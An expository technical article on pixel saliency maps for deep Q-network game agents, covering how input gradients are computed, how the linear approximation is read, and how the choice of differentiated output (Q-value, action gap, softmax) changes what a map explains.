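# Pixel saliency maps from the gradient of Q-values in deep Q-network agents

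## What a deep Q-network computes and what a saliency map is meant to show

A pixel saliency map is an image that shows how strongly each pixel of a neural network's input affects one of the network's outputs. Researchers first drew such maps for image classifiers, where the output might be the score for the label "dog". The technique also works on agents that learn to play video games from the screen, in particular the deep Q-network (DQN). A DQN is a neural network that takes recent game frames as input and outputs one number per available action, estimating how much reward the agent will collect if it takes that action next. To make the map, one picks an output and computes its gradient with respect to the input pixels, which is how fast the number would rise or fall if a given pixel became slightly brighter. The size of that rate sets the pixel's brightness in the map.

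People make these maps because a DQN offers little else to inspect. Its behaviour depends on several hundred thousand weights, none of which has a meaning on its own that a person could look up. A picture with bright spots on the ghosts in Ms. Pacman looks like an explanation, but whether it is one depends on what the chosen number stands for.

### From frames to Q-values

In reinforcement learning, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′ at each time step. In Atari 2600 games, a standard testbed, the state comes from the screen, the actions are joystick moves and button presses, and the reward is the change in score. Rewards often arrive long after the action that earned them, so the agent tries to maximise the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay. If γ is 0.99, a point scored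 a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point scored now.

A deep Q-network estimates the highest discounted reward that an agent could expect after taking action a in state s. This estimate, Q(s,a), is called the Q-value. The network has to estimate because the game has too many possible screens to list the true values in a table.

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced the DQN and trained it on seven games. They converted each colour frame to greyscale, shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacked the last four frames into one input. In Breakout, the stack shows the ball's position and direction, whereas a single frame shows only its position. The agent acted on every fourth frame in most games, so the stack spans about a fifth of a second of play. It contains 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, and the gradient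 behind a saliency map has one entry for each.

The input then passes through a convolutional layer, which slides 16 filters, each 8 by 8 pixels, across the stack in steps of four pixels. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the patch it covers, and a rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes a positive sum on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A second convolutional layer applies 32 filters of 4 by 4 to the first layer's output, again followed by ReLUs. Its output goes to 256 ReLU units, each connected to everything in the layer below, and the final layer computes a weighted sum for each action without a ReLU. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) used the somewhat larger layout that later became common, with three convolutional layers.

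Mnih and colleagues gave the network a separate output for each action, so a single run yields all the Q-values, whereas earlier designs took the action as an input along with the frames and needed one run per action. The agent takes the greedy action, the one with the highest Q-value, though during training it sometimes acts at random to explore. Each output has its own gradient, so a Breakout frame has four possible saliency maps and a Seaquest frame has eighteen. A map therefore means little unless its maker states which output it was computed from.

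### What training supplies, and what it leaves out

A photograph in a classifier's training set comes with a correct label. A game frame comes with no correct Q-value, so DQN training builds a substitute from the next step of play:

y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

Here y is the target for Q(s,a), and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state. The value of an action should equal the reward it earns plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the game ends at that step, the target is r alone. Training draws past steps at random from a large memory, computes the squared difference between y and Q(s,a), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Because the target depends on the network's own output, it changes as the network learns. Later DQNs make it more stable by computing y with a copy of the network whose weights are held fixed for a while.

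This procedure doesn't mark any pixel as important. Mnih and colleagues gave the network only the video, the rewards, a signal for the end of a game and the list of legal actions. If a filter learns to respond to the ball in Breakout, it does so because that improved the network's predictions, and the network can likewise learn to use anything else on the screen that correlates with future reward. The score display may be one example, since Wang and colleagues found it highlighted in one of their saliency maps for the racing game Enduro. Researchers draw these maps largely because the training data don't show which regularities the network learned.

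The rewards used in training also determine what a Q-value measures. Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards during training, so that every gain counted as 1 and every loss as −1. Their network's Q-values therefore estimate discounted clipped reward, in which a target worth ten points counts as much as one worth two hundred. Li, Sycara and Iyer dropped the clipping in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (a 2017 paper, posted online in 2018) because it makes objects of different worth hard to tell apart. Anyone who reads a saliency map as a ranking of objects by value should first check whether the agent was trained on clipped rewards.

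A trained network's value estimate can still follow events on the screen closely. Mnih and colleagues plotted the predicted value over 30 frames of the submarine game Seaquest. It jumped when an enemy appeared at the left edge, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back to roughly its old level once the enemy was gone.

### Two gradients, and where the second came from

In work on DQNs, "gradient" can refer to two different derivatives. The training gradient is the derivative of the prediction error with respect to the weights, and it is used to update them. For the 2013 network with four actions, it has roughly 680,000 entries. The input gradient, which is used to make a saliency map, is the derivative of one Q-value with respect to the pixels. It has 28,224 entries, and computing it leaves the weights unchanged and requires no reward or target. Backpropagation computes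 both gradients, which is probably why people confuse them. When a prediction exactly matches its target, the training gradient for that example is zero, but the input gradient can still be large.

Researchers used input gradients to explain classifiers before applying them to Q-networks. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed explaining a single prediction by the gradient of the class probability at that input. The sign of each entry gives the direction of a feature's influence, and the size gives its strength. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied a similar idea to convolutional networks by taking the gradient of a class score with respect to the image and displaying its magnitude as a picture. Wang and colleagues (2015) applied that method to a Q-network to illustrate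 a new architecture, with one map for how good the state is and another for how much the action matters. Li and colleagues (2017) wrote the method explicitly as a first-order Taylor expansion (a straight-line approximation around the current frames), replacing the class score with the Q-value of the greedy action. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, repeated the formulation. Both papers included the pixel map largely for comparison with their own method, which masks whole objects and records how the Q-value changes.

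### Three questions that one picture invites

The mathematics survived the move from class scores to Q-values intact. The interpretation got harder, because somebody who looks at a map of a game frame may have any of these questions in mind:

- Which pixels would change the estimated reward?
- Which pixels would change the choice of action?
- Which objects does the agent use, across many states?

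The basic map, the input gradient of Q(s,a) for the greedy action, describes the estimated reward and nothing else on the list. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish an agent's behaviour (what it does), its outcomes (the reward it actually collects) and its predictions (estimates of those outcomes), and they argue that earlier work often blurred them. A Q-value is a prediction. In an earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), they examined applying Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, to an agent's value function. They concluded that the result explains the value function as a predictor and has no relation to how the agent behaves or performs. Their analysis doesn't cover gradients, but the conclusion seems to apply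 to them too, since both methods start from the same number. So a map can be accurate even when the estimate is wrong. DQNs substantially overestimate rewards in some games, and the gradient of an inflated Q-value still correctly describes how small changes to the input would raise or lower it.

The choice of action depends on differences between Q-values, and these can be tiny. For a trained agent on Seaquest, Wang and colleagues report an average action gap (here the Q-value of the best action minus that of the second best) of about 0.04, against an average state value of about 15. Suppose, using invented numbers on that scale, that "up" has a Q-value of 15.04 and "down" has 15.00. Brightening pixel A a little adds 0.50 to both, so A is bright on the saliency map for "up", but the agent still goes up. Brightening pixel B by the same amount subtracts 0.03 from "up" and adds 0.03 to "down".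 The Q-value of "down" is then higher by 0.02, so the agent goes down, even though B is about 17 times fainter than A on the map for "up". A viewer who took the brightest pixels to be the reasons for the move would pick A, when it is B that changes the agent's choice.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, attribute the problem to the network's outputs, each of which encodes both the value of the current state and the value of an action in it. A classifier can have a similar problem when one change to an image raises several class scores at once, but Q-values normally share a large component. Iyer and colleagues encountered this problem in practice when their Ms. Pacman agent chose to go right. The pixel map gave some sense of the area involved, but they could not tell from it which objects mattered or why the agent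 chose that direction.

Most published claims based on saliency maps concern objects. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of them, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. In all 46, the salient areas stood in for what the agent focuses on. Of these claims, 21 used gradient maps of the kind Wang and colleagues introduced, and none of the 21 was checked with a further experiment. Atrey and colleagues also point out that people use saliency maps to ask about the pixels in one image when studying a classifier, but usually to learn about behaviour over many frames when studying a game-playing agent.

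A saliency map uses a derivative taken at a single input, so it shows which pixels matter near that input, and these may differ from the pixels that matter in general. Baehrens and colleagues illustrated this difference before anyone applied the method to games, using a toy problem in which one of two classes fills a triangle in the plane. Both coordinates matter equally for telling the classes apart over the whole data set, but near two of the triangle's sides the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate. Likewise, a faint paddle in the map of one Breakout frame is weak evidence that the agent ignores the paddle, because the ball may be far away. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of play or a single action, and a map of one frame almost certainly belongs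 in the last group. Explaining the policy requires many maps and a way to add them up. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) begins to do this and describes most earlier work with saliency maps on such agents as exploratory. Even then, the sums are over pixels, so someone has to decide which pixels belong to an object such as a ghost.

A saliency map also shows only how small pixel changes affect the predicted reward. Simonyan and colleagues interpret a large derivative as marking a pixel that needs to change least to affect the score most. The gradient gives the rate of change at the agent's current frames, so it is reliable for a slight brightening or darkening. Many viewers want to know about a larger change, such as how removing the ghost would affect the Q-value. That would change dozens of pixels at once by large amounts and switch some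 ReLU units on or off, so the rate at the original frames may be a poor guide to the new Q-value.

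## Deriving the linear approximation and reading its coefficients

The argument for drawing a gradient as a map starts with a model simple enough to read without one. Simonyan and colleagues consider a classifier whose score for some class is linear in the image I:

S(I) = wᵀI + b

Here I is a vector of all the pixels, w holds one weight per pixel, and b is a constant. The term wᵀI is the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by its weight. If a pixel has a weight of 3, brightening it by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, regardless of its original brightness or the values of the other pixels. All pixels share one brightness scale, so the size of a weight measures how strongly the score depends on that pixel. Sorting the weights by size ranks the pixels, and the ranking is the same for every image.

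A deep network has no such list of weights, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Simonyan and colleagues therefore replace the network, in the neighbourhood of one image, with the linear function that fits it best there, which is its first-order Taylor expansion. Iyer and colleagues and Li and colleagues take the same step with the Q-value of the greedy action in place of the class score. If s0 is the current frame stack and s is a stack close to it, then

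Q(s,a) ≈ Q(s0,a) + wᵀ(s − s0), where w = ∂Q(s,a)/∂s at s = s0

The Q-value near s0 is the Q-value at s0 plus, for each pixel, the change in that pixel times its derivative. Multiplying out the bracket gives the form that Iyer and colleagues print:

Q(s,a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where b = Q(s0,a) − wᵀs0

The papers on Q-networks give no formula for b, which is easy to get wrong. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, write the approximation as wᵀx + b and set b equal to the network's output at the current image, x0. That value of b is correct for the form wᵀ(x − x0) + b. With wᵀx + b, it makes the approximation differ from the network's output by wᵀx0 at x0, where the two should agree. The error doesn't affect a saliency map, which uses only w, but it would invalidate any check of the approximation against the network.

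The derivation doesn't depend on the output being a class score, so it applies unchanged to Q-values. Simonyan and colleagues also expected the pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object the class is named after. Their support for this was experimental, as it doesn't follow from Taylor's theorem. They used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, with a colour segmentation step that spread the salient region over the whole object. The network had learned from image labels alone, and the method reached an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which had more supervision. This is decent evidence that the expectation holds for photographs, but a Q-value for "go right" doesn't name an object, so there is no obvious place in the frame where its large derivatives should be.

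### Backpropagation to the pixels

Backpropagation computes all 28,224 pixel derivatives of one Q-value in a single backward pass. It starts at the chosen Q-value, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and works towards the input. At each layer of the 2013 DQN, whether a convolution, a ReLU or a linear layer, it converts the derivatives with respect to the layer's outputs into derivatives with respect to its inputs.

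In a linear layer, each output z_j is a weighted sum of the inputs x_i plus a bias, with W_ji as the weight from input i to output j. Raising x_i by a small amount moves every z_j at the rate W_ji, and the effects add up:

∂Q/∂x_i = Σ_j W_ji · ∂Q/∂z_j

The bias drops out, since it doesn't change when the input does.

In the backward pass, a ReLU leaves the derivative unchanged if its input was positive in the forward pass, and otherwise replaces it with zero. The ReLU's slope is undefined at an input of exactly zero, and the rule that Simonyan and colleagues give sets the derivative to zero there too.

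A convolution is a linear layer that uses the same few weights at every position. Suppose a filter with weights (k1, k2, k3) slides along a row of pixels one step at a time. The pixel x3 enters the first output with weight k3, the second with weight k2 and the third with weight k1, so

∂Q/∂x3 = k3 · ∂Q/∂z1 + k2 · ∂Q/∂z2 + k1 · ∂Q/∂z3

The backward pass applies the weights in reverse order, so Simonyan and colleagues describe it as a convolution with the flipped filter. The first layer of the 2013 DQN has 16 filters, each 8 by 8 pixels, that move four pixels at a time. A pixel away from the border falls inside four patches, so its derivative is a sum over 64 units.

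Iyer et al. and Li et al. used a network that also has three max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The derivative goes to the position that supplied that value, and the other positions get zero.

Training uses the same backward pass but can stop it one layer earlier. As Ayyar and colleagues note, training doesn't change the input and so doesn't need derivatives with respect to it, whereas a saliency map requires the pass to continue to the pixels. Some of the literature, including the survey by Saulières, describes this as computing the Jacobian of the DQN, the matrix with one row of pixel derivatives per output. A saliency map for one action shows one row of this matrix.

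Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the result of all these steps as a single sum over the paths from the pixel to the output. Each term is the product of the weights along one path and the slopes of the ReLUs on it, so a single ReLU that is off removes every path through it from the sum. A pixel is dark when its sum is near zero, and the map looks the same whether nearly all the paths run through ReLUs that are off or many paths are open but their positive and negative products cancel.

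### A network with three pixels

A network small enough to compute by hand makes this concrete. It has three pixels with values between 0 and 1, three hidden units and two actions:

h1 = ReLU(2x1 − 0.6)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − 0.3)
h3 = ReLU(x3 − 0.9)

Q(left) = 3h1 + 4h2 − 10h3
Q(right) = h1 + 4h2 + 0.5

Let the current state be s0 = (0.5, 0.8, 0.2). The inputs to the three ReLUs are 0.4, 0.5 and −0.7, so h1 = 0.4, h2 = 0.5 and h3 = 0. This gives Q(left) = 1.2 + 2.0 − 0 = 3.2 and Q(right) = 0.4 + 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.9, so the greedy action is left.

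The backward pass for Q(left) starts with the output weights 3, 4 and −10. The first two ReLUs are on and leave 3 and 4 unchanged, while the third is off and turns −10 into 0. Multiplying 3, 4 and 0 by the respective first-layer weights 2, 1 and 1 gives the gradient (6, 4, 0).

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Input to its ReLU | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Slope of the ReLU | 1 | 1 | 0 |
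| Weight from pixel to unit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight from unit to Q(left) | 3 | 4 | −10 |
| Gradient of Q(left) | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Gradient times pixel value | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0 |

The constant is b = 3.2 − (6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2) = 3.2 − 6.2 = −3.0, and the linear approximation is

Q(left) ≈ 6x1 + 4x2 − 3.0

We can test the approximation by lowering x1 from 0.5 to 0.4. It predicts that Q(left) will change by 6 × (−0.1) = −0.6. In the network itself, h1 falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and Q(left) falls from 3.2 to 2.6, a change of exactly −0.6.

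The Taylor approximation is exact here because a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, joined at the points where units switch on or off. For a curved function, it would have been slightly off. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) states that the first-order expansion has no error as long as both inputs lie in the same linear region, meaning that one can move from one to the other without the gradient changing. Here the region around s0 contains every state with x1 above 0.3, x2 above 0.3 and x3 below 0.9. Sixt and Landgraf give no bound on the error outside such a region, and a large enough change to this small network's input does produce a wrong prediction.

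The coefficient for x3 is zero even though the largest weight in the network, −10, is on that pixel's path. A map of Q(left) would leave x3 black, which is correct for small changes, since moving x3 from 0.2 to 0.25 does not change the Q-value. But the zero does not mean that the network has learned to ignore x3. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a known property of raw gradients is that a feature can change the prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero if the function is flat at the current input.

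The constant b is the sum of the active units' biases, each multiplied by its effect on the output. While the first two units are on and the third is off, Q(left) equals 3(2x1 − 0.6) + 4(x2 − 0.3), and the parts that don't involve a pixel add up to 3 × (−0.6) + 4 × (−0.3) = −3.0. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that the output of any ReLU network equals the gradient times the input, plus a matching sum over the biases.

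A saliency map shows w but not b, so it can miss a change that alters the agent's action. If further training raised the constant in Q(right) from 0.5 to 1.5, Q(right) would become 3.9 and the agent would go right, but the gradients of both Q-values, and so both maps, would stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret note that a linear function of D pixels has D + 1 parameters, while a map has only D numbers. From this they prove that, in general, a saliency map that depends only on the local linear function cannot contain enough information, together with the input, to recover the output. Their method adds a second set of scores for the biases.

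### Sensitivity and contribution

The last two rows of the table give different rankings of the pixels. x1 ranks first by gradient (6 against 4), while x2 ranks first by gradient times pixel value (3.2 against 3.0). Both rankings are valid because they measure different things. The gradient is the pixel's sensitivity, or how fast the Q-value would change if the pixel changed. Gradient times pixel value is the pixel's contribution, or how much of the term wᵀs comes from that pixel at its present brightness.

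Ancona and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two investments. Capital in ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, and an investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. An extra dollar is better put into the second investment, where it returns $10 instead of $1.05. But the first investment supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000, and the second only $10,000. (The paper prints the last figure as $1,000, which doesn't fit its own total.) They call the gradient a local attribution and gradient times input a global one. "Global" here still refers to a single input, not to behaviour over many states.

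The pixel saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues and of Iyer and colleagues show how sensitive a network's output is to each pixel. A caption that describes the bright pixels as having "contributed most" to a Q-value is therefore wrong, at least about how the map was made.

Drawing each pixel's contribution instead of its gradient comes closer to what many viewers have in mind, but it has drawbacks on game frames. Most of the screen in Breakout is black, and if black has the value 0, every black pixel has a contribution of exactly 0, however large its gradient. Something appearing in the empty patch just ahead of the ball could strongly affect the Q-value, but a contribution map would show nothing there. The map will also tend to trace the outlines of whatever is bright on the screen. Ancona and colleagues observe that multiplying by the input often makes maps sharper, and that it is unclear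 how much of the sharpness comes from the original image.

Contribution also depends on which brightness counts as zero. Suppose each pixel in the same network is stored as its difference from mid-grey, 0.5, with the biases adjusted to keep every Q-value the same. The gradient is still (6, 4, 0), but the contributions change from (3.0, 3.2, 0) to (0, 1.2, 0). Pixel x1 supplied nearly half of the total before, but now supplies none because it is mid-grey. Such shifts occur in practice; Simonyan and colleagues trained their classifier on images centred on zero. A change of units, by contrast, affects the gradient but not the contributions. Storing brightness from 0 to 255 divides every derivative by 255. Comparing raw numbers between two agents therefore requires knowing how each one's pixels are scaled.

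Despite their name, the contributions also don't add up to the Q-value. In the example they sum to 6.2, while Q(left) is 3.2, and the difference is b. Srinivas and Fleuret show that gradient times input accounts for the full output of a ReLU network without biases, which need not be linear, so Sarpong and Commey are slightly too strict when they write that this holds only for linear networks. Gradient times input uses the gradient at the current frames, so it gives the drop in the Q-value that the approximation at s0 predicts if the pixel goes black. Going black is usually a large change for a pixel, and the prediction is only as good as the approximation is at that distance. The quantity is not the first-order term of an expansion around the origin (an all-black input), as Sarpong and Commey describe it. That term would use the gradient at the black input, which is (0, 0, 0) in the three-pixel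 network because every unit is off there.

### What the sign means, and what the absolute value hides

A positive derivative means that brightening the pixel raises the Q-value and darkening the pixel lowers it. A negative derivative means the reverse. In the three-pixel network, none of the derivatives at s0 is negative. In a state with x3 at 0.95, however, the third unit is on and the gradient of Q(left) is (6, 4, −10), so a small increase in x3 lowers Q(left).

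The sign of a pixel's derivative shows whether slightly brightening that pixel would raise or lower the Q-value, so it doesn't by itself distinguish threats from rewards. Suppose a ghost's presence lowers the Q-value. If the ghost is bright on a dark background, brightening its pixels makes it stand out more, so their derivatives will tend to be negative. If the ghost is dark on a light background, brightening its pixels makes it fade, so their derivatives will tend to be positive. Iyer and colleagues read the sign of their object saliency maps as marking "good" and "bad" objects, which they can do because they compute those maps by removing the object. Reading a pixel gradient this way requires checking the colours of the object and its background.

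Simonyan and colleagues plot the absolute value of the gradient, and later work on game agents does the same. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) takes the gradients of an agent's value estimate and of the log-probability of its action, and discards their signs before making its maps. Maps made this way still show where the output is sensitive, but they lose two kinds of information.

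Taking the absolute value of the gradient discards the direction of each effect, so we can no longer predict what several changes do together. With the gradient (6, 4, −10), brightening x1 and x3 by 0.02 each changes Q(left) by 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08. The absolute values (6, 4, 10) tell us only that the change is at most 0.32 in either direction. Taking the absolute value also discards information about motion, which is the reason a DQN has a frame stack. A filter can detect movement by subtracting an older frame from a newer one, which gives the same screen position a positive derivative in one frame and a negative one in the other. After the absolute value, this filter looks the same as one that adds the two frames and responds to anything bright that stays still.

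Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison of methods because the absolute value hides whether a pixel raises or lowers the output. But their results also give some reason to use the absolute value. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the signed gradient-based methods they tested were poor at predicting whether removing pixels would raise or lower the score. If the signs are mostly noise, dropping them loses little. The comparison didn't include a Q-network, which is much smaller, so it seems sensible to compute the signed gradient, look at it, and take the absolute value only for display.

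### Which pixels "need to be changed the least"

Simonyan and colleagues offer a second interpretation of the map, in which a derivative of large magnitude marks a pixel as one of those that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". Iyer and colleagues adapt this sentence to Q-values, and Li and colleagues use almost the same words. In their version, the derivative's value, rather than its magnitude, indicates which pixels "need to be changed the least to affect the Q-value".

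Two things are missing. "Magnitude" has become "value", which for the gradient (6, 4, −10) moves x3 from first place to last, behind even a pixel that has no effect. Iyer and colleagues' formula for the map is the bare derivative, without the absolute value that Simonyan and colleagues include, so it doesn't settle which ranking they meant. They probably meant magnitude, since they want to rank pixels by influence and cite Simonyan and colleagues for the method. But someone who reimplements the map from the formula alone could draw strongly negative pixels as the darkest in the picture.

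Omitting "the most" matters more for the logic. Even a tiny change to a pixel with a non-zero derivative affects the Q-value, so the least change that has some effect is vanishingly small for every such pixel, and the sentence no longer gives a way to rank them. Ancona et al. and Ayyar et al. keep both "magnitude" (or "absolute value") and "the most" when they restate the idea for classifiers.

Even the original wording is a little imprecise, because it asks for the smallest change and the largest effect at once. Fixing either one makes it precise. To lower Q(left) by 0.06 at s0 by changing one pixel, the change needed is 0.06 divided by the size of the derivative, which is 0.01 for x1 and 0.015 for x2. No small change in x3 is enough. If the change is instead fixed at 0.01, the effects are 0.06 for x1, 0.04 for x2 and 0 for x3. Both versions rank the pixels by the size of the derivative.

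The ranking applies to pixels changed one at a time. When all the pixels can change together, the most efficient small change moves each in proportion to its own derivative, because the gradient points in the direction of steepest ascent, as Baehrens and colleagues note. In a full frame stack, pixels that are individually unimportant can therefore matter a lot together. If each of the 28,224 derivatives had a size of only 0.01, and each pixel moved by 0.01 in the direction that raises the Q-value, the linear approximation would predict a total rise of about 2.8. Ancona and colleagues name adversarial perturbations, tiny changes chosen to disrupt a network's output, as a practical use of this kind of information. Similarly, part of an object can be important even if no single pixel in it is. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a classifier that can recognise a bicycle with any one pixel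 missing, but not so easily with a whole wheel missing.

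## Choosing which output to differentiate

The derivation works for any output of a network, so it leaves open which one to use. A classifier has two candidates for each class. Its last layer produces a raw score z_c, also called a logit, and a softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the raw score for a class rather than its probability. They gave their reason while describing another technique, which generates an image that maximises the output for one class. A class's probability can rise because the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted the optimisation to focus on the chosen class. They also tried maximising the probability, but the images were less clear. They used the raw score for their saliency maps too, without giving a separate reason.

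A DQN has no softmax after its outputs, so adding the same amount to every Q-value changes the predicted returns, whereas adding the same amount to every logit in a softmax classifier leaves the class probabilities unchanged.

### A shift common to all outputs

Adding the same amount to every raw class score leaves the probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this amount can be any function g of the image, which changes the gradient of every raw score by the gradient of g. They conclude that the gradient of a raw score is meaningless on its own. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) constructs such a case by making all the raw scores of an image classifier depend strongly on the units in one corner of its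 last pooling layer. This changes maps based on the raw scores without changing the probabilities.

Adding 5 to every Q-value doesn't change the greedy action either, but it makes the predicted reward 5 too high. Training counteracts this because, with γ at 0.99, the shift raises the prediction by 5 but the target by only 4.95. That leaves an error of 0.05 at every step except the last step of a game, where the target includes no next step and the error is the full 5.

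The objection to raw class scores therefore applies to a Q-value map only when the map is used to explain the agent's choice of action. Two networks that choose the same action in every state can have completely different maps. The gradient of Q(s,a) is still a sound description of the predicted reward, because training determines the level of the Q-values.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour differentiating probabilities for classifiers, partly because the gradient of the correct class's probability, unlike the gradient of its raw score, captures a pixel's whole effect on the training loss. With the target held fixed, a DQN's loss depends on the frames only through Q(s,a), so by the same reasoning the Q-value is the output to differentiate. This suits a study of the agent's value predictions but not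 of its choice of actions.

Wang and colleagues note that, for an agent that always acts greedily, the value of a state is the Q-value of its best action. The usual map, which differentiates the greedy action's Q-value, therefore shows how sensitive the state's estimated value is to each pixel. The action named in the caption only identifies which output was largest.

### Five candidates in the three-pixel network

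The three-pixel network from the previous section shows how much the choice of output matters.

| Output | Value at s0 | Gradient | Question the map answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q(left), the greedy action | 3.2 | (6, 4, 0) | What changes the reward predicted for the agent's own choice? |
| Q(right) | 2.9 | (2, 4, 0) | What changes the reward predicted for going right instead? |
| Action gap, Q(left) − Q(right) | 0.3 | (4, 0, 0) | What changes the preference for left over right? |
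| Mean Q-value | 3.05 | (4, 4, 0) | What raises or lowers the Q-values on average? |
| Softmax probability of left | 0.57 | (0.98, 0, 0) | What changes the standing of left among all the actions? |

Pixel x2 is salient for Q(left) but irrelevant to the choice of action, because brightening it by 0.01 adds 0.04 to both Q-values and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

We can also use the gap gradient, but not the gradient of Q(left) alone, to estimate how large a change in x1 would alter the decision. Dividing the gap of 0.3 by the derivative of 4 gives 0.075, so lowering x1 from 0.5 to 0.425 should produce a tie. In the network, both Q-values do become 2.75 at that point.

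To make a gap map, one has to subtract the signed gradients before taking the absolute value. In the Seaquest-like example from the first section, pixel B subtracted 0.03 from "up" and added 0.03 to "down", so subtracting its signed derivatives gives −0.06. Subtracting the finished maps gives zero because pixel B is equally bright in both, even though it changes the agent's move.

### What a softmax over Q-values adds

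With two actions, the softmax gradient is the gap gradient multiplied by a positive number, so the two maps look the same once scaled for display. With more actions, differentiating the softmax gives

∇P(a) = P(a) (1 − P(a)) [∇Q(s,a) − Σ_b α_b ∇Q(s,b)]

The sum runs over all actions other than a, and α_b is the softmax weight of action b among them. The bracket compares the chosen action with a weighted average of the others, in which actions with higher Q-values get more weight. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives an equivalent result for Grad-CAM, a method that draws a coarse map from gradients at a late convolutional layer. The paper describes the choice between raw scores and probabilities as still debated for classifiers.

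A classifier is trained with the softmax in place, so its raw scores have a suitable scale for the softmax, whereas the scale of Q-values depends on the game's rewards. If the gaps between Q-values are all around 0.04, the weights α_b are nearly equal and the softmax map compares the action with the plain average of the others. If the gaps are in the tens, nearly all the weight falls on the runner-up. The factor P(a)(1 − P(a)) also shrinks quickly as the gaps grow. With two actions and a gap of 10, it is about 0.00005. Lerma and Lucas report the same problem in classifiers, where gradients tend to vanish as the probabilities approach 0 or 1, and suggest the logarithm of the probability as a third option. The logarithm makes no visible difference to a plain gradient map of one frame, because it divides every pixel's derivative by the same number, P(a).

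Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tested whether such comparisons make a difference in classifiers. They took nine ImageNet networks and changed each image by at most 0.003 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by one of four gradients. Following the gradient of the raw score, or of the raw score minus the mean of the others, mainly raised the raw score. Following the gradient of the raw score minus the runner-up, or of the softmax-weighted comparison, raised the probability and the accuracy. (Their printed formula for the mean version leaves out the division by the number of classes, so anyone reusing it should put that back.)

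A second experiment is closer to the case of a game frame in which two actions are nearly tied. Eriksson and colleagues tested a bird classifier on images whose second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They blurred every region except those with positive values in that species' map. The second species' average probability relative to the top species rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with Grad-CAM maps of the raw score, and to 0.76 with the softmax-weighted version.

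These results support comparing outputs when the question is about a choice, though none of them come from a Q-network. Subtracting the mean worked poorly, but that may not hold for a DQN. Eriksson and colleagues found that subtracting the mean hardly changed Grad-CAM maps, which they attributed to the tiny weight each rival class receives. A DQN for an Atari game has at most 18 actions, and their Q-values share a large component, so subtracting the mean probably removes much more.

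### Naming the alternative

Computing an action gap requires choosing a second action, and with 18 actions there are 17 options. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) reviews research which finds that people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened rather than some particular alternative. The alternative determines which causes are relevant. For example, oxygen helped a barn burn down, but it doesn't explain why that barn burned and the neighbouring ones did not. Similarly, pixel x2 supports left and right equally, so it doesn't explain a preference for one over the other.

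The runner-up action is a natural default but can be a poor choice. If two joystick positions do nearly the same thing in a game, the gap between their Q-values may be mostly estimation error, and its gradient will show which pixels affect a difference that doesn't matter to play. Somebody who wants to know why Ms. Pacman didn't turn towards the cherry should compare the chosen action's Q-value with that of the turn, whatever its rank. The caption should name both actions. The alternative should also stay the same across a sequence of frames, because a change of runner-up can by itself make the map jump.

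*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) is a precedent for explaining the difference Q(s,a) − Q(s,b). It divides this difference among features of the expected future, which the agent predicts separately for each action, and uses the less preferred action as the baseline. Its explanations therefore use predicted features, not pixels, and are only as meaningful as those features.

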